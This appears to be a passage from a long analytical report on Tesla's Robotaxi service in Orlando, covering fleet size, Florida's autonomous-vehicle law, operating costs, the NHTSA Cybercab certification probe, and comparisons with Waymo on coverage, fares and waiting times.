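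The mileage gives Tesla's explanation some support. It grew steadily from July to October, whereas it should have stayed flat and then jumped if the fleet had been waiting for one big release. However, small software improvements every few weeks would produce much the same growth. Outsiders would need to know which version the cars were running on which dates to separate the two explanations, and NHTSA lets companies keep that confidential even in crash reports.

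Musk's standard of no injuries would keep a fleet small even if the software drove well. If the cars have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, about the human average, Tesla could expect one every 11 months at July's pace of roughly 5,900 unsupervised miles a day. At the recent average of 153,000 miles a day, which may include supervised driving, it should expect one every 13 days. Cars ten times safer would still have one about every four months at that mileage. Testing can't eliminate injury crashes, so a company that wants a large fleet has to accept some injuries. Tesla's growth since July suggests that it now does, despite Musk's stated goal.

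Tesla also gathers evidence slowly with a small fleet, since 30 cars would need almost three years to cover 6 million miles. It must therefore rely mostly on simulation and on customers who supervise FSD. In a new city, the taxis can mainly check for unexpected local conditions.

Musk described this kind of local check in April, when an investor asked about unsupervised driving in customers' cars. He said Tesla would release the software gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe, because some places have a particularly complex intersection, bad road markings or difficult weather. The Orlando launch fits that approach, since Tesla had cars in the area for about two months before the first public ride and its zone leaves out downtown.

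Local checks cannot explain why so few cars serve the streets that Tesla has already approved, because a tenth car on Semoran Boulevard runs the same software on the same road as the first nine. But ten cars will meet a rare failure sooner than nine, and they make more work for the staff who look after them.

In a petition to NHTSA, the petitioner alleged that Robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. These limits usually apply only at certain hours, so the software must recognize when they are in force. The agency began reviewing the petition on October 9 and listed no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). It has not yet established whether the allegation is true. Local checks should catch such a fault, so if the allegation is true, Tesla's validation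 either missed the problem or let it through.

### Florida's rules

Moravy blamed the slow expansion on regulations that are "different city by city", CTV News reported. That explanation does not apply to Orlando, because Florida bars its cities from regulating driverless cars.

The main state law is section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (Florida Senate, 2024). A fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed human operator and may drive with nobody inside. The automated driving system is legally the operator. The law also allows a remote employee to drive the car while nobody is in it, if the vehicle meets the state's equipment rules.

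Florida's Section 316.85 does not require a permit. It applies the state law for companies such as Uber and Lyft to driverless ride services, except for provisions that apply only to human drivers. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs in the Sunshine State* that under the 2016 version, companies needed no additional permit, license or approval from any state or local body. The state amended the law in 2019 but did not add a permit requirement to this section.

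That makes it puzzling that *Tesla Q2 2025 Earnings* (Saleem, 2025) listed Florida among the places where Tesla was seeking regulatory permits for Robotaxi. The company may have used "permits" loosely, or meant access to airports.

Insurance is the main condition Florida sets for a ride service like this. According to the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025), each car must have at least $1 million of primary liability cover for death, injury and property damage while it is logged on to the network or carrying a passenger. It also needs personal injury protection and cover against uninsured drivers. Either the car's owner or the ride network can buy the policy. These requirements raise the cost of each car but do not limit the number of cars.

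Local governments may not impose any tax, fee or requirement, including for-hire vehicle rules, on driverless cars or the companies that run them. Airports and seaports, however, may charge reasonable fees and decide where the cars wait and pick people up. This could help explain why Tesla's cars stop short of the terminals at Orlando International, but not why they stay out of downtown, where the city has no more power over them than it has on Lee Vista Boulevard.

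Waymo opened in Orlando five months before Tesla under the same law, which also suggests that the law isn't what keeps Tesla's fleet small. Elluswamy said in July that Tesla wanted to eventually open whole states at once instead of going city by city. Florida's law already allows that, so Tesla must have had some other reason for opening only parts of three metro areas.

Moravy may have meant something less formal, such as briefing police and fire crews on how to stop, move and open a car with no driver. These briefings take time in every city, but they are not a legal requirement that differs from city to city, and they take about as long for 500 cars as for five.

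Texas also bars cities from adding their own rules, although it introduced a state authorization for driverless operators in 2026. California is much stricter. A company there needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for driverless rides. Kothari gave those rules as the reason for the safety drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars.

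Moravy's explanation works for some states, including California and Nevada, but not for differences within a state. Austin and Houston are under the same Texas law, yet Tesla's driverless mileage in October was overwhelmingly in Austin.

### Charging, cleaning and rescue

Taneja's "kinks" were in operations as well as software, though he did not list them. The operational ones could come from the jobs a taxi driver does besides driving, such as refueling the car, clearing out the trash, noticing a soft tire and talking to the police after a crash. A driverless service has to find someone else to do these jobs.

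Charging is the most visible limit on fleet size. Brett Hauser, who runs the charging company Voltera, says in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) that a robotaxi depot needs 4 to 12 megawatts of power, and that sites with enough power and the right zoning are hard to find in a city center. Sites on the outskirts are easier to find, but cars based there drive more empty "dead miles" between rides or on the way to a charger.

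A shortage of power is unlikely to be keeping the Orlando fleet small. If a Model Y uses about 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, a 200-mile day takes 60 kilowatt-hours. Thirty cars would need 1,800 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 75 kilowatts, which is less than a single fast charger can supply. A thousand cars would average 2.5 megawatts, or 7.5 if they all charged during the same eight hours. Tesla would need a depot of the size Hauser described only at that scale.

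Tesla has been planning a Robotaxi depot in Irving, near Dallas. In May, Alvarez (2026) reported in *First look at Tesla's Robotaxi depot in Irving, Texas* that the permits cover a 35,000-square-foot warehouse with 16 fast-charging stalls and space for dispatch, repairs and cleaning. If each car used a stall for 45 minutes a day, 16 stalls could in principle charge about 500 cars.

Reports seem to have linked only one Florida site to Robotaxi, the Clermont service center where Basenor reported the cars with camera washers in May. Nobody has confirmed that the cars still use Clermont, which is at least 30 miles by road from the Orlando zone. If they do, one return trip a day would use 60 miles, nearly a third of a 200-mile day, and take the cars well outside the zone where Tesla offers driverless rides. Tesla could avoid this by parking and charging the cars closer to the airport, which would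 not be difficult for a handful of cars.

Remote assistance matters more to the economics. Tesla started in Austin with a dedicated team of teleoperators for only a dozen or so cars, Saleem wrote. If a teleoperator costs $25 an hour and a car averages 11 miles an hour, including stops and waiting, then one teleoperator per car costs about $2.27 a mile, more than twice the per-mile rate that Tesla charged in Orlando at launch. If each teleoperator looks after 20 cars, the cost falls to 11 cents a mile. Tesla cannot profit from a larger fleet until the cars need help rarely enough for a few people to cover many of them. Outsiders do not know its current ratio of teleoperators to cars.

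If a car has a flat tire, or stops in a flooded street and a teleoperator cannot move it, someone has to drive out and collect it. Because Orlando now has 24-hour service, Tesla needs local staff for this at all hours, and they cost nearly as much for six cars as for 60.

These fixed costs make it expensive to run a few cars in each of many cities. Yet Tesla opened Orlando and Tampa on the same day, before it had filled Austin and Dallas. That fits better with Elluswamy's account that Tesla wanted to prove its software in many places than with operations being the main constraint. Operations may still partly explain why the Austin fleet, close to Tesla's headquarters and a factory, then grew much faster than the fleets in other cities.

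### Whether Tesla is short of cars

Tesla had enough vehicles and money for a larger Orlando fleet. It builds more Model Ys in an hour than it probably had in the whole Orlando fleet for months after the launch. A thousand extra cars at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, and Tesla reportedly had about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Elluswamy said in July that Tesla had set its Cybercab production targets to roughly match the growth it expected in unsupervised miles. Car production was therefore not setting the pace of the rollout.

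Tesla may have been reluctant to add Model Ys that it expected to replace soon, but this is a weak reason to keep the Orlando fleet small, because Tesla could sell surplus cars or move them to another city. In April, the company told investors that the Cybercab would begin to replace the Model Y once production started and would eventually be the most numerous car in the fleet, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026).

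The Cybercab could lower the cost of each ride because it has a smaller battery than the Model Y and leaves out controls and mirrors. Each $10,000 that Tesla saves on a car cuts costs by about 3 cents a mile if the car lasts 365,000 miles. Tesla would save far more by having one remote worker cover 20 cars instead of one, so the cheaper car helps most once the software is reliable enough to need little human help.

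The Cybercab's two seats are enough for most trips. Teslarati reported that 6% of Waymo trips carried three passengers and 3% carried four, so a Cybercab could have handled about nine trips in ten. That share may be lower in Orlando, where many visitors travel as families. Tesla requires children to ride with an adult, so a parent with two children could not use a Cybercab. Tesla would have to keep some Model Ys in Orlando or give up those riders.

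### The Cybercab investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin. The agency announced the investigation the next day, and the Associated Press covered it that same day in *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (NOTUS, 2026).

The dispute is about how Tesla certified the Cybercab. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The government does not approve designs before they go on sale, but NHTSA can check compliance afterwards. Many of those standards assume a human driver. One requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no brake pedal.

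Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met every applicable federal safety standard. The agency is examining how much that statement depended on Tesla's own decision that some standards do not apply to the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

On September 10, NHTSA followed up with a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). The order contained 21 requests and carried penalties of up to $139 million if Tesla failed to answer fully and truthfully. One request asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable. Lambert expects Tesla's main defense to be that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself.

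The argument has some force, since a brake pedal is no use in a car that nobody drives. But NHTSA is already rewriting the standards to deal with such cars, and it would have less reason to change the pedal rule if that rule already left them out. It had begun work on eight changes over the previous year, including rules for brake pedals and mirrors, and the old rules stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

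Another request concerned whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers (2026) explained in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that, if it had, removing them afterwards might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption, as Zoox did for its own robotaxi. Zoox received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). But federal law has long capped such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The Cybercab line could build that many in about a week at full capacity, so an exemption under that cap would have left most of that capacity unused.

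Tesla's answers were originally due on September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla responded, but its public filing is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information, Rivers reported on November 6, so outsiders cannot judge how good the answers are. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any decision since.

Tesla kept adding Cybercabs to its fleet through November without waiting for NHTSA to decide whether their certification was valid. Moravy said in October that Tesla also aimed to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers before the end of the year. If NHTSA decides that the certification was invalid, Tesla may have to modify the cars or take them off the road, which would cost more with every car it builds.

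This risk affects Orlando little for now because riders there get the Model Y, which has ordinary controls. Attractions Magazine wrote that several Cybercabs had appeared around the city but were still in testing. Florida's rules would not stop Tesla from adding them to the Orlando service, so the main legal uncertainty is the federal investigation.

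## What an Orlando rider gets, and how it compares with Waymo

Tesla is probably slightly cheaper than Waymo, Orlando's other driverless service, but it goes to few of the places people there most want to reach. Waymo covers a much larger area, including much of the International Drive tourist strip, but it too leaves out Walt Disney World and, at least until the airport approves the service, Orlando International.

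### Waymo's Orlando service

Waymo began 24-hour service in late February with a few dozen cars covering nearly 60 square miles, according to WFTV's *Waymo driverless taxis launch in Orlando*. The zone ran from neighborhoods west of downtown south along Interstate 4 and Florida's Turnpike. The service was first open to invited riders, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026) reported that the company opened it to everyone on April 15, after carrying more than 60,000 riders in the city.

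On October 27, Waymo announced that it was adding 53 square miles to its Orlando service area, for a total of 120 (Attractions Magazine, *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions*, 2026). That total is nearly five times the probable size of Tesla's launch zone. Much of the new area is on the east side, where coverage nearly doubled (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Riders can now also reach City Hall, the Dr. Phillips Center for the Performing Arts and the Orlando Science Center. Waymo also added neighborhoods including Belle Isle and Pine Castle, a few miles west of Semoran Boulevard, so its zone is now close to Tesla's and may overlap it.

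Waymo's coverage also has gaps. It includes Universal Orlando, but the cars do not pick up or drop off at Universal CityWalk or Epic Universe, according to Attractions Magazine. Elsewhere, riders choose from the stopping points in the app and may have to walk to one.

Waymo may add Orlando's airport next. By November 9, it had finished test runs to and from the terminals and was waiting for airport officials' final approval, according to WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026). Waymo launched in San Antonio on the same day as in Orlando and has served the San Antonio airport since October 14, according to its *From the road* (2026). Orlando's delay therefore probably has more to do with local approval than with the technology.

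Waymo's nationwide freeway pause in November probably changed little for Orlando riders. Waymo launched there on surface streets only, and no local outlet seems to have reported that it later added freeways. If the pause lasts, it will matter more once Waymo serves the airport, because drivers normally take a highway from the terminals to International Drive.

Waymo also now offers accounts for teenagers in Orlando, one of eight cities to get them (Greenberg, 2026, *Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo*). Tesla requires an adult in the car with anyone under 18, so of the two services, only Waymo lets teenagers ride alone.

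Local riders have complained about how Waymo's cars drive. Attractions Magazine described social media posts about trouble around Universal, including one that appeared to show a Waymo entering an intersection before the light turned green. The magazine's editor saw another Waymo stopped at a red light nearly two car lengths past the line. These are isolated sightings, and nobody has collected similar ones for Tesla's much smaller Orlando fleet.

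### What a ride costs

At Tesla's launch fare of $3.25 plus roughly $1 a mile, a six-mile trip costs about $9.25. No local outlet seems to have reported a fare change since July.

Waymo's prices depend on trip length and demand. At launch, the company estimated that a typical 15-minute drive would cost about $10. In April, Alex Cook of WKMG took a Waymo from ICON Park to SeaWorld and an Uber back. Each ride took about 20 minutes. The Waymo cost $11.80 and the Uber $8.98.

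Those two Waymo prices are 59 to 67 cents a minute. A six-mile trip on surface streets takes 18 minutes at 20 mph, so a Waymo would cost roughly $10.60 to $12, or about $1.35 to $2.75 more than a Tesla. Attractions Magazine also found Robotaxis "a bit less expensive" than Waymo on average.

Tesla's price advantage should be larger in slow traffic, because it charges for distance and not for time. ICON Park and SeaWorld are about three miles apart by road. Tesla doesn't serve that route, but at its rates the fare would be about $6.25, little more than half of what Cook paid Waymo.

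Uber's price advantage over Waymo in Cook's test shrinks if the rider tips. A 20% tip would raise the $8.98 fare to about $10.78, a dollar less than the Waymo fare. One ride in each direction is weak evidence, since Uber's prices change with demand too.

These price differences are small compared with the value of the time lost in a long wait. A rider who saves $1.35 to $2.75 by choosing a Tesla that arrives 15 minutes later than a Waymo saves between $5 and $11 per hour of extra waiting. Local outlets also reported that Tesla's fares don't rise at busy times. Higher fares would deter some riders and leave cars for the rest. Without them, a shortage of cars leads to longer waits and refused bookings.

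### Test rides in Texas

Attractions Magazine's staff posted a video of their first Tesla Robotaxi ride in Orlando, but their article gives no waiting time. The detailed tests were all done in Texas before the Orlando launch.

Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) describes the worst trip. At 4:55 p.m. on a Monday, a reporter in Dallas tried to go about 5 miles from Southern Methodist University to City Hall. The app offered no car for 36 minutes, then found one 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway, took nearly 35 minutes on surface streets, and stopped at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. The journey took about an hour and 45 minutes. Uber had shown an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride.

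The Dallas reporter took at least two more rides. For both of the other downtown destinations, the app proposed a drop-off about 15 minutes' walk away. On one ride, the car missed the same left turn four times and made it only after the reporter contacted a remote attendant. In Houston, a second reporter completed one ride. The app canceled her next booking and then found no cars for half an hour, so she took an Uber.

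Reuters' most useful evidence is from Austin, where a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April, or about 168 times. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of checks. On 27% of checks, the app had no cars available. These figures are better evidence than the rides because they cover good days as well as bad ones.

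A Bloomberg reporter then took 10 rides in Austin, three of them with a safety monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Waits ran up to 30 minutes, and at times the app refused bookings because of high demand. One car arrived but would not start the trip, and the remote assistant told the reporter to call another, which was 13 minutes away. A different car dropped the reporter in an alley behind a coffee shop, where it briefly blocked a truck.

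Musk had acknowledged some of these problems in April, blaming "convenience issues" in which a car programmed for maximum safety gets "paranoid" and stuck. It might fail to cross a railroad or keep driving in circles around a construction site. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, saw the problems as likely signs that the technology was not ready. Whatever the cause, a rider whose car gets stuck needs another one, even if the first car is safe.

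### How long an Orlando rider waits

Nobody seems to have published Tesla's Orlando waiting times for autumn 2026. In May, Robotaxi Tracker was collecting waiting times only for Austin and the Bay Area. The best available way to gauge the waits is to ask which causes of the Texas delays also exist in Orlando.

Tesla had very few cars in Dallas and Houston when those services opened. Axios found that a tracker counted two in Houston, and Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) cited one in each city. Orlando's zone is about the same size as Houston's was then. If Orlando has about six cars, near the low end of the plausible range, it has several times as many as Houston did, but still too few for dependable service.

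Distance should not cause long waits in Orlando. In a five-mile square with a regular street grid, two random points average 3.3 miles apart by road. At 20 mph, a single free car would take about 10 minutes to reach a rider. Austin's zone covered 244 square miles in April, and the same calculation gives an average of more than 10 miles, or about half an hour, if only one car is free.

The bigger risk is that every car is busy. Suppose six cars receive 10 requests an hour at random times, and each ride occupies a car for 25 minutes, including the drive to the pickup. The Erlang loss formula, a standard formula for telephone lines, predicts that about one request in eight will come when every car is busy. With 60 cars and 100 requests an hour, the demand per car is the same, but the predicted share falls below one in 500 because a larger fleet is more likely to have a free car during a random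 burst of requests.

An Orlando rider can therefore expect a reasonably short wait when a car is free, but sometimes no car will be available. How often that happens depends on demand, which Tesla has not disclosed. The zone leaves out the main tourist areas, so demand may be low enough for just six cars to meet it.

It is harder to tell whether Orlando riders will see the driving faults reported in Texas. Tesla has updated its software since the spring, and the Orlando zone leaves out downtown, the kind of area where Dallas riders had the most trouble with drop-offs. But Dallas City Hall was inside the service area Tesla had advertised, so an Orlando rider would do better to check the exact drop-off point in the app than to rely on the map.

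### The trips the zones leave out

Many visitors' trips in Orlando begin or end at the airport or the theme parks, so a large service zone that leaves out both can still be of little use to them.

| Destination | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Airport terminals | No | Awaiting approval in November |
| Walt Disney World | No | No |
| Universal Orlando | No | No stops at CityWalk or Epic Universe |
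| SeaWorld and ICON Park | No | Yes |
| Downtown | No | Yes, with more coverage since October |

A visitor who flies in, stays on International Drive and spends two days at Disney, one at Universal and one at SeaWorld needs 10 rides to get to and from the airport and the parks. Tesla could provide none of them. Waymo could provide only the two SeaWorld rides door to door, plus part of the journey to Universal for someone willing to walk. If the airport approved Waymo's service, it could provide four of the 10 rides door to door.

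Tesla would need to serve both the terminals and International Drive to be useful to this visitor, whose hotel is also outside the zone. For now, its riders are mainly people who live, work or stay near Semoran and Lee Vista boulevards.

Waymo's October expansion also shows why square miles are a poor measure. The 53 new square miles help residents of the added neighborhoods and people going to a show downtown, but they do not make any more of the visitor's 10 rides possible. The airport terminals occupy far less land and handle more than 50 million passengers a year. 1% of those passengers would be about 1,400 driverless taxi riders a day.

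### Buses and drivers

Greenberg reported in July that critics say Waymo could undermine publicly run transit. They worry that buses and trains will lose riders to driverless cars, along with the fares and public support that keep routes running. Greenberg also noted that Waymo has offered people incentives to use both its cars and transit. These incentives could help transit if they bring in people who live too far from a stop to walk, but could hurt it if those people later take the car all the way. Neither Waymo nor its critics appear to have published Orlando ridership figures that would settle the question.

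The Uber driver who took Cook back to ICON Park said of Waymo's cars, "I hate them," because they were doing his job. One driver's opinion doesn't show how much work others have lost, but Waymo's early passenger numbers allow a rough estimate. Waymo carried 60,000 riders in about 50 days, or 1,200 a day. If each took one ride that a human driver would otherwise have provided, and a full-time driver gives 16 rides a day, Waymo replaced the work of about 75 drivers. The true number could be higher, because some people rode more than once, or lower, because some shared a car or would have driven themselves.

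Supporters reply that driverless cars could prevent crashes and help people who cannot drive, WKMG reported. Mayor Buddy Dyer welcomed Waymo as another way for residents and visitors to get around. At launch, Waymo said it was working with Lighthouse Central Florida, which serves people with vision loss. In October, Attractions Magazine said it had asked whether the partnership was still active but had not yet received an answer. Better access would help blind riders, but it would not replace the income drivers lose.

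Tesla's effect on either group must be much smaller. If six cars each gave 24 rides a day, about Waymo's national average in July, they would provide 144 rides a day, as many as nine full-time drivers.
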